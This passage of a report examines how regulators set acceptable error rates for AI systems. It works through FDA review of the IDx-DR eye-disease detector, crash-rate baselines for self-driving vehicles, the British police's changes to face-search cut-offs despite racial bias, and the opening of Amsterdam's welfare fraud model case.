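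The regulator then checks the company's work. In its software guidance, the FDA asks for a risk management plan with the acceptability criteria and a method for judging overall residual risk, according to the consultancy RegDesk. For IDx-DR, the agency reviewed the list of hazards, the safeguards and the trial. It also looked at whether novice operators could get usable photographs from at least 80% of patients, and at which future software changes would need a new submission. It concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks. The submission included no specific information on patients' perspectives, according to the agency's decision summary.

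The FDA's rules for later devices of this type require developers to test sensitivity and specificity and report confidence intervals, but set no minimum for either measure. Other researchers have still treated the IDx-DR figures as a general standard. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020) describes 85% and 82.5% as cut-offs "mandated" by the FDA. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (2026) tests AI that looks for hazards in patients' messages against a benchmark of 80% for both measures, which it traces to the IDx-DR trial. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators commonly copy existing limits, but the FDA's reasoning doesn't apply to patients' messages, because retinopathy progresses slowly enough for a second test to help, while a message about chest pain may need an answer the same day.

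### Performance in use

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system and accepts contractual liability for the results. Accuracy is harder to measure in those clinics than in a trial. Specialists examine the people the software refers, which reveals needless referrals, but missed cases can stay hidden because the people it clears may not have another eye exam for a year or more.

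Published evidence on such products is uneven. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) found 36 eye-imaging AI products that regulators had approved in Europe, Australia or the US. Seven had no published evidence of performance, and the other 29 had 131 studies between them. Of those studies, 49 were independent of the manufacturer and only 11 were interventional, meaning that researchers changed patients' care and observed the effect.

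Some of the better evidence concerns access and large screening programmes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. It also describes a test of EyeArt, a rival system, which had a sensitivity of 95.7% across 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England. It is less certain whether patients keep more of their sight, because, as *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) points out, most studies measure accuracy rather than outcomes. Nichol et al. (2026) report an expert panel's consensus that trials of autonomous AI should also consider whether patients can get care after the AI refers them.

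### How much error people will accept

Researchers have also asked clinicians and patients what they would tolerate. In a survey of Australian dermatologists, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), 30.3% said that an AI supporting diagnosis must match the error rate of the *best* dermatologist. In the same survey, 24.6% would trust AI to diagnose skin cancer and 39.4% would not, while 41% felt too inexperienced with AI to rate its current accuracy. If eye specialists also required AI to match the best practitioner, they would compare the detector with the best ophthalmologist a patient could see, and the 33% and 34% sensitivities in the older studies would be irrelevant.

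Patients seem less concerned about who makes the decision. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (2026) used conjoint analysis, in which people rank imaginary services that differ in several features and researchers infer how much each feature matters. The error rate and the presence of a second check mattered far more than whether a human or an AI decided. Whether the checker was human or AI made almost no difference, although in free comments patients often preferred a human to make the final decision with AI support. The study shares a weakness with Fischhoff's survey because it recorded stated preferences, and nobody had to wait longer or pay more for the second check.

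Doctors who use AI for paperwork tolerate frequent errors. *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026) surveyed British GPs, including 141 who use AI to write up consultations. Of those users, 44% found errors in 10–30% of the documents, yet 52% considered the errors insignificant or minor. A GP can correct a bad note before it does harm, but a patient whom LumineticsCore wrongly clears may not be checked again until the next screening.

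## Self-driving vehicles: safe compared with whom

IDx-DR's answers could be checked against expert gradings, but a self-driving car has nothing equivalent. It meets situations that nobody listed beforehand and will sometimes crash, so lawmakers have to decide what crash rate to accept. Britain's law compares the vehicle with a good human driver. The European Union's rules suggest a threshold of one death per 10 million hours of operation.

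### A driver or a number

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, which will guide decisions on whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without them. A vehicle could achieve only one of these aims. For example, a robotaxi as safe as a careful driver would still add to road deaths if its passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

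"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department's consultation paper on the draft principles, explains that adopting it for machines took several years. The Law Commissions, which review the law for the government, proposed three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise they disagreed. The Commissions recommended that the transport secretary decide. When the government later proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

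The draft has ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it because Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce meaningful statistics, some police collision records are unreliable, and crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority also looks at behaviour, but uses a more specific driver for comparison. For automated lane-keeping systems, it is considering a standard based on someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

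The EU's figure of one death per 10 million hours appears in a footnote to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles. The figure is "indicative" and based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria and can use a different measure if they show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service. The EU therefore also uses human driving as its baseline, and the figure is one way to express it.

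A limit per hour is also stricter per mile for faster vehicles. At 25 mph, a vehicle covers 250 million miles in 10 million hours, so the limit allows four deaths per billion miles. That is a little below the British average of about five and far below the American average of about 11. A shuttle moving at 10 mph could cause ten deaths per billion miles and still meet the limit.

The EU regulation also contains what amount to red lines. If the system cannot avoid endangering someone, it must not weigh lives by personal characteristics or put the people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside. Both rules apply no matter how often such a situation arises.

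### The rules in late 2026

The British consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. ITS UK, an industry body, called the principles a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The principles were still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. In *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, Salisbury (2026) reports the Institute of the Motor Industry's complaint that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles.

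Lightwood (2025), then a transport minister, said in the written answer *Driverless Vehicles* that Parliament must also approve the final text. In a later answer, he said the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, but companies could seek permits for driverless passenger pilots from spring 2026. Wolmar (2026) reports in *London is the big test for driverless cars* that the roughly two dozen test vehicles in London still had safety drivers in October 2026. Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic, objects that ministers, rather than Transport for London, control the timetable. He welcomed the call in the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) for more local accountability.

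In June 2026, a UN forum adopted identical rules for self-driving cars under two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 treaty will accept each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such arrangement. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

The new global rules for driverless vehicles require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). To show this, the manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft uses this approach instead of a single performance metric. In September a UN working party was still revising guidance on how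 to interpret the rules, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. That guidance will matter a lot because two assessors could judge the same safety case against different ideas of a competent driver.

### Which human?

In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 100 serious crashes per 100 million miles. Drunk, distracted and speeding drivers cover a tenth of those miles but cause 40 of the crashes. The remaining, careful drivers have 60 crashes in 90 million miles, or 67 per 100 million. If they all had new cars with automatic emergency braking and similar aids, and the aids prevented 30% of their crashes, their rate would fall to 47. A robotaxi company with a rate of 80 would be safer than the city's drivers on average, but less safe than the careful drivers, with or without those aids.

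| Baseline | Serious crashes per 100 million miles | The robotaxi, at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 100 | 20% fewer |
| Sober, attentive driver | 67 | 20% more |
| The same driver with driver assistance | 47 | 71% more |

The company could truthfully advertise a safer ride than the average driver offers, even though a careful driver with a modern car would be much safer driving themselves. The 30% figure is hypothetical, but driver assistance does reduce crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found in 2022 that emergency braking with pedestrian detection cut pedestrian crashes by 27%. As such systems spread, the baseline becomes harder to beat. AI companies that judge marginal risk must also choose which baseline to use.

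The Department for Transport prefers to compare self-driving vehicles with careful drivers rather than average ones, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Its tenth principle is that comparisons should use British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Police record crashes, but nobody records how many miles these drivers travel, so researchers have to model their crash rate.

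A crash in January 2026 shows what such a model can leave out. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model of a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Federal investigators asked whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time. Waymo's modeled human started at the same speed and place as the car, so the comparison tested reactions but couldn't show whether a careful driver would already have slowed down.

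In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving argued that the state should license automated driving systems only if they promise less harm than human driving, which it called a **positive balance of risks**. If a system meets that standard, the commission held, the remaining unavoidable risks are not a reason to keep it off the road.

A positive balance can still leave some people worse off. If automated vehicles cut a country's annual road deaths from 1,000 to 700, the balance would be positive even if pedestrian deaths rose from 200 to 250. The commission said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The British draft similarly says that vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to a group of road users. It doesn't define "disproportionate", so in this example the transport secretary would have to decide whether 350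 fewer deaths among everyone else made 50 more pedestrian deaths acceptable.

### Thirty million hours

Even with an agreed number, developers would struggle to show that a vehicle met it. If a vehicle causes λ deaths per hour on average, the chance of no deaths in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, a vehicle exactly at the limit must have no more than a 5% chance of a clean record by luck:

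e^(−λ*T*) ≤ 0.05, which gives *T* ≥ 3/λ (approximately).

Statisticians call this the **rule of three**, and it also produced the 3,000 error-free cases in the hospital example. For the EU's one death per 10 million hours,

*T* = 3 × 10,000,000 = 30,000,000 hours.

A hundred cars driving day and night would need 34 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars averaging 25 mph. The EU figure is stricter and requires 750 million miles at that speed.

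The test is also hard to pass. A vehicle exactly at the limit would fail 95% of the time, and even one ten times safer would have about a one in four chance of causing at least one death in 30 million hours. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but developers keep updating their software. An update that fixes one fault may introduce another, so somebody has to judge how much of the old record still applies.

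A large fleet can collect the hours quickly. The International Energy Agency counted 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, according to CTV News. If each drove 12 hours a day, they would drive 35 million hours in a year. But they belong to different companies, run different software, and are already carrying passengers. Road testing can therefore confirm that a vehicle met a limit on deaths, but it does little to help decide whether to allow the vehicle in the first place.

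### The record so far

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates sooner. For an American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's method requires only 3.9 million injury-free miles.

The most detailed results come from Waymo. Its researchers, Kusano and colleagues, compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human crash rates in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The Department for Transport also cites their findings of 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. Serious crashes are rare, so the 95% confidence interval for the 85% figure was wide, from roughly 40% to 99%. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90% in these crashes, based on 127 million miles up to September 2025.

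The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would only rule out death rates above 2.4 per 100 million miles, about twice the American average. Far fewer serious injuries probably means fewer deaths, but a vehicle could be excellent at avoiding ordinary collisions and still handle some rare, lethal situation badly.

Waymo mainly compares its vehicles with the average driver, but other studies use stricter baselines. Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, many of which have driver assistance. The stricter baseline made little difference because Waymo's lead was so large.

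The margin was narrower against an attentive human. In 2022 Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with either its own software or a model of a human who never looks away. The software avoided 75% of the collisions, and the modelled human avoided 62.5%. This comparison is closer to the one British law requires, but Waymo built both the software and the human model.

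The department points out that these results come from one operator and may not apply to others, or to Britain. Crash rates can also miss bad driving that happens to hurt no one. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. A limit on injuries would not have caught this, but a rule about obeying traffic law would. Britain's decision to test behaviour before allowing vehicles on the road therefore looks sensible, provided that the government also monitors crash figures afterwards. The Act requires it to do so and to report every year.

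### From the whole car to one detector

A limit of one death per 10 million hours is of little use to an engineer training software to spot pedestrians. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) helps translate requirements for a whole system into requirements for a single machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the guidance in 2021, using a pedestrian crossing as an example.

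Engineers start with a requirement for the whole vehicle, which must stop if a pedestrian is on the crossing. They then work out what each part of the car has to contribute. The object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in the correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. That is still too vague to test, so they restate it in terms of the camera image. The detector must find people with an accuracy of at least 93% and place them within five pixels of their true position. It must also work across the expected range of lighting and with people in any pose.

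These requirements determine what data the engineers need. If the car will drive at dusk, the training and test images must include dusk. A separate verification stage uses images the developers did not train on, and the last stage checks the component again once it is installed in the car. At each stage the team records its evidence and reasons, which become part of the safety case.

A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h needs about 27 metres to stop, assuming the braking performance that the EU regulation uses for an ordinary car. Detection at 50 metres therefore leaves 23 metres, or 1.4 seconds, before it must start braking. A camera taking ten images a second would take 14 in that time.

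The 93% is more surprising, because a car that missed 7% of pedestrians would be a menace. But the figure applies to single images. To see how it might relate to the EU limit, assume that the developer allots a tenth of the permitted deaths to this hazard, or one per 100 million hours. If the car has to stop for a pedestrian once an hour and one failure in ten is fatal, it may fail in one encounter in 10 million. A detector that missed a pedestrian in 7% of images, at random, would miss the same person seven times running with probability

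0.07⁷ ≈ 1 in 120 million,

which is comfortably within the limit.

That argument depends mostly on the detector missing people at random. But a person in a dark coat whom it misses in one image is likely to be missed in the next. If one pedestrian in 100,000 were invisible to the detector in every image, the car would fail 100 times more often than the limit allows, however accurate the detector was on average. A second sensor such as radar helps only if it misses different people. A developer has to search for the kinds of people and conditions that defeat the detector. Under AMLAS, the developer should provide evidence of this search, but that evidence can't guarantee that the search has found them all.

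Regulators can also set limits between these two levels. The European Commission requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle need only slow by 20 km/h before impact. An inspector can test a vehicle against both rules on a track in an afternoon, but passing is weak evidence of how it will behave in untested situations.

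### Waiting for a safer car

Kalra returned to the question with David Groves in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), also for RAND. They compared allowing automated vehicles once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across 500 possible futures, early deployment nearly always saved more lives, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

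Little of that gain comes from the 10% safety advantage. If such vehicles drove a tenth of American miles, they would prevent about 1% of road deaths, or roughly 400 a year. Most of the gain depends on the assumption that vehicles improve as they drive, so that an earlier start brings much safer vehicles sooner. If developers could learn as much from simulation or from cars with safety drivers, waiting would sacrifice less of that gain.

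The argument also depends on the public tolerating early crashes. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

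Surveys suggest that people want a much larger margin than 10%. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. To be tolerable, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents would find a risk broadly acceptable only if it was about 100 times lower than the current traffic risk.

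Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) used three American studies with 4,566 participants to examine why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than the average driver. One reason was a general distrust of algorithms. Another was that most people think they drive better than average, so a car only slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. Many are wrong about their own driving, but their reasoning is sound, because the average driver is the wrong baseline for anyone who really is careful. In the British government's workshops, people were also more willing to accept the "careful and competent" standard once they understood that it meant better than average.

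These are expressed preferences, which the respondents did not have to act on. Waymo's customers, who take hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, reveal a different preference. But the pedestrians around them did not choose the risk as the riders did, so the number of rides is poor evidence of what the public as a whole will tolerate.

Being four to five times as safe means 75–80% less risk. Waymo's estimated reductions in serious injuries exceed that, although the low end of the interval in the 56.7-million-mile study does not. No fleet has shown anything close to a hundredfold improvement. Regulators who licensed a new company whose vehicles were only 10% safer than the average driver would be relying on RAND's model against the stated wishes of most people in these surveys. The case for doing so was stronger in 2017, when no company had a safer vehicle. Where a much safer fleet already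 operates, a new company whose vehicles are safer than the average driver could still make the roads more dangerous by taking that fleet's passengers.

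## Police face search in Britain: a threshold changed by its users

British police use software to compare photographs of unknown suspects with about 19 million mugshots in the Police National Database. The software suggests a match only if two faces are similar enough to pass a cut-off. The police could change this cut-off whenever they liked, whereas a contractor locked IDx-DR's software during its trial. In 2024 police chiefs raised the cut-off after tests found that the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. They reversed the change a month later, after forces complained of getting fewer leads.

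### Scores and cut-offs

Face recognition software converts a face into a set of numbers called a template. It compares two templates and gives the pair a *similarity score*, usually between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a cut-off, and the software ignores any pair that scores below it. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some police forces use 0.6 for live cameras. Scores from different products are not comparable, so 0.6 in one may be stricter than 0.8 in another.

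*Live* face recognition scans people as they walk past a camera and compares them with a watchlist. *Retrospective* face recognition searches stored photographs for a person seen in an image from a past incident, such as a frame from a doorbell camera. In both, a blurred picture of the right person can score low and a similar-looking stranger can score high. As with the eye-disease detector, lowering the cut-off finds more of the right people but also flags more of the wrong ones.

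Suppose 50,000 people walk past a live camera. With a false-match rate of 0.1%, the police get

50,000 × 0.1% = 50 false alerts,

and with a rate of 0.01% they get 5. Suppose also that 20 wanted people are in the crowd, and that the looser setting catches 18 of them and the stricter one 15. With the looser setting, 18 of 68 alerts are correct (26%). With the stricter one, 15 of 20 are (75%). Catching three more suspects costs 45 more false alerts, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the suspects have done and what happens to the people the software wrongly flags.

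### What the laboratory found

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, provides the database's search software, which comes from the company Cognitec. It commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). They placed a picture of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody images, divided equally between Asian, Black and White men and women. They then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people whose pictures they had left out.

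With no cut-off, the software ranked the correct person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but it also suggests somebody when the suspect isn't in the database. For each cut-off, the table shows how often the software found the right person and how often it returned a false match for someone who wasn't in the database.

| Cut-off | Right person found | False match: everyone | White | Asian | Black |
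|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At 0.80, the false-match rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. It was also higher for people under 42 than for older people. These figures are imprecise. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, and the White rate appears to come from a single volunteer. But the gap between White people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

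At a threshold of 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software missed more people from some groups than from others. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. Which inequality matters more depends on how one defines fairness. Amsterdam faced the same problem with its welfare fraud model.

The laboratory's figures also show what the police gain and lose by lowering the cut-off. Suppose the police run 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people not in it, and lower the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.80.

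| Person in the photograph | Extra suspects found | Extra searches with a false match |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 18 | 0 |
| White woman | 18 | 1 |
| Black man | 36 | 4 |
| Asian woman | 4 | 30 |
| Asian man | 0 | 49 |
| Black woman | 14 | 87 |

Some of these differences may be due to chance, but the overall gap is large. The lower cut-off adds almost no false matches when police are looking for a White man, but about six for each extra suspect found when they are looking for a Black woman. Most of the people wrongly suggested belong to the same group as the person in the photograph, so in a search for a Black woman they are mostly other Black women.

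The test was easier than police work in two ways. Most of the photographs were good, whereas police often have only a poor frame from a security camera. The real database is also about 105 times larger, and every extra face is another chance of a lookalike. If each had the same independent chance of matching, the false-match rate of 0.2% at a cut-off of 0.85 would become

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁵ ≈ 19%.

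Faces are not independent in this way, so 19% is only a rough estimate. Still, the laboratory's percentages probably understate how often a search of the full database returns a stranger.

### The reversal

The Home Office received the laboratory's initial findings between March and October 2024, according to its ministerial answer in the House of Lords, *Biometrics* (2025). In December 2025, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, revealed how the police had responded. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates forces, then ordered a higher cut-off, but reversed the decision the following month.

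NPCC documents give the reasons for both decisions. The higher cut-off "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and gender. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, about 3,500 would produce a possible match instead of 14,000.

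Some of the lost leads were the false matches that the higher cut-off was meant to remove, so the police didn't necessarily identify 75% fewer suspects. But they probably lost more correct matches than the laboratory's figures suggest, because poor photographs score lower. The reported figures don't include how many of the lost leads were correct, which one would need to know to judge whether the reversal was reasonable.

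The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists what cut-off the police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests gives the chance of finding a person who is in the database as over 99% at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, only cut-offs of about 0.80 or lower reach 99%, which suggests that the police use one in that range. At those cut-offs, false-match rates differ widely between groups. The Home Office says the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances".

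Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, but the Home Office did not publish the laboratory's report until 4 December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of it only about a week before publication. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointed not to have heard sooner, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

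### Can reviewers catch the mistakes?

The police case for a lower cut-off is that the software only makes suggestions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and the police are supposed to find other evidence before they act. If these checks work, a false match wastes a few minutes of staff time, while a missed match could leave a rapist free. Home Office tests found a sevenfold increase in correct matches after an upgrade in 2021. As of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database.

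That last point is weak evidence, because people the police arrest may never learn that software picked them out. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that in January 2026 officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. He had never visited the town. He spent ten hours in a cell. Choudhury says that when he asked whether the suspect looked like him, the officers laughed at how little the two men resembled each other. His photograph was in the database because police had wrongly suspected him of something else in 2021, then released him without charge.

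Thames Valley Police accepted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But it denied racial profiling, arguing that officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest. That comparison was supposed to catch the error and had failed to do so. In a separate case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man it had wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd in a list of possible matches.

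Two cases don't show how often reviewers fail. But even good reviewers would not necessarily remove the inequality. If they rejected 95% of false matches in every group, the rate at a cut-off of 0.80 would fall from 9.9% to about 0.5% for Black women, and from 0.1% to 0.005% for White women. Far fewer people would come under suspicion, but Black women would still face about 100 times the risk. To close the gap, reviewers would have to reject a larger share of false matches for Black women than for White women.

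The laboratory tested only the software and did not measure how well the reviewers perform. The Home Office later asked the police inspectorate to examine these safeguards, and expected the work to start by the end of March 2026, about 18 months after police chiefs learned of the bias. The inspection would have been more useful before the chiefs lowered the cut-off. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design", according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

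### Live cameras and the Bridges judgment

Britain's Public Sector Equality Duty legally requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. The leading case on how it applies to face recognition is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). South Wales Police had used live face recognition about 70 times and scanned Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, twice. He won on three of five grounds, according to Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020).

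One problem was discretion. The force had no clear criteria for whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could place the cameras, so too much depended on individual officers. Another was bias. The force had not tested the software properly, and the manufacturer had not given it the information it needed. The court held that a public body can't use a lack of evidence as an excuse, as Goulding (2021), in *Bridges v South Wales Police*, explains. (Goulding is a lawyer at Liberty, the campaign group that supported Bridges and is the parent organisation of Liberty Investigates.)

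Forces stopped using live cameras for nearly two years after the judgment. The National Physical Laboratory tested the live software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in 2023, and forces used the results to choose a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.6, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. POST gives a false-positive rate of 0.0003%, which would mean about one false alert for every 330,000 faces scanned. A watchlist is also much smaller than the national database, so it contains fewer lookalikes.

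The Metropolitan Police cited the 2023 tests as evidence that its software was unbiased, but Fussey said there was too little data to support this. His objection is reasonable because a small test can easily miss a real difference. In the later test of the database software, the false-match rate at 0.85 was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, but the laboratory found the variation at that setting too small to be statistically significant. Essex Police paused its use of live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that in August 2026 the ICO urged police forces that use face recognition to follow its recommendations and improve their data governance.

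A second court case concerned Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker whom officers stopped near London Bridge in February 2024 after a live camera matched him to a picture of his brother. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo argued that the Metropolitan Police still had too much discretion. The High Court ruled against them in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The force's policy now allows live cameras only at crime hotspots (including places where missing people are likely to be), for protective security, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The judges considered this policy, which also has detailed criteria for watchlists, materially different from the one in Bridges. The claimants didn't rely on the equality duty, so the judges did not decide whether the police had done enough about bias.

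Neither judgment specifies what cut-off the police should use. As Goudie notes in *PSED* (2020), the equality duty governs how a public body makes a decision rather than what it decides. Bridges therefore gives the police a strong reason to look for bias, but what they must do when they find it is less clear. The NPCC could argue that it considered the results and relied on human reviewers. An argument based on convenience would be weaker, and Fussey thinks it is unlikely to withstand legal scrutiny.

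### Who should set it

Responsibility for the database search is split. In a written answer, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, described the Home Office as the system's provider and the forces as its users (Home Office, *Police*, 2025). The forces had to assure themselves that they were meeting the equality duty. In practice, the organisation that changed the cut-off in 2024 represented the people who wanted more leads. Liberty (2026) argues that the police "cannot be left to mark their own homework" and wants independent oversight.

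The government opened a consultation on a new legal framework on the day it published the laboratory's report. The consultation ran until 12 February 2026, and the Home Office published the government's decisions on 4 November in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A new independent watchdog will advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Independent testing for bias will be compulsory. The government will write a legally binding code of practice in consultation with the watchdog.

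The announcement doesn't say whether the code will set the cut-off or leave it to the police. Compulsory testing alone won't prevent bias, because the same software can pass a test for bias at one cut-off and fail it at another. The Home Office says the software it has bought to replace Cognitec's "can be used with no statistically significant bias". The false-match rates of the existing software also showed no statistically significant bias at 0.85, but that did not protect anyone when the police chose a lower cut-off. A rule that requires testing therefore needs to cover the cut-off too, or at least require the police to publish it and explain any change.

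In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, broadly welcomed the plans but asked who would decide whether a particular use is acceptable, how national technical standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The answers may come in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November. The Home Office had expected the replacement software to be in use in 2026, but now says forces can start introducing it in 2027.

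## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: fairness defined in advance

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, a machine-learning model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose a measure of bias before the model affected anyone, made fair results a condition of continuing, and stopped when it could not show that the model met that condition. British police, by contrast, were already using their face-search software when their chiefs learned that it was biased.

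Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, reported on the model in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law barred the city from handing over applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. According to Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI*, nobody is known to have done this before. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

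### What the city ruled out

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

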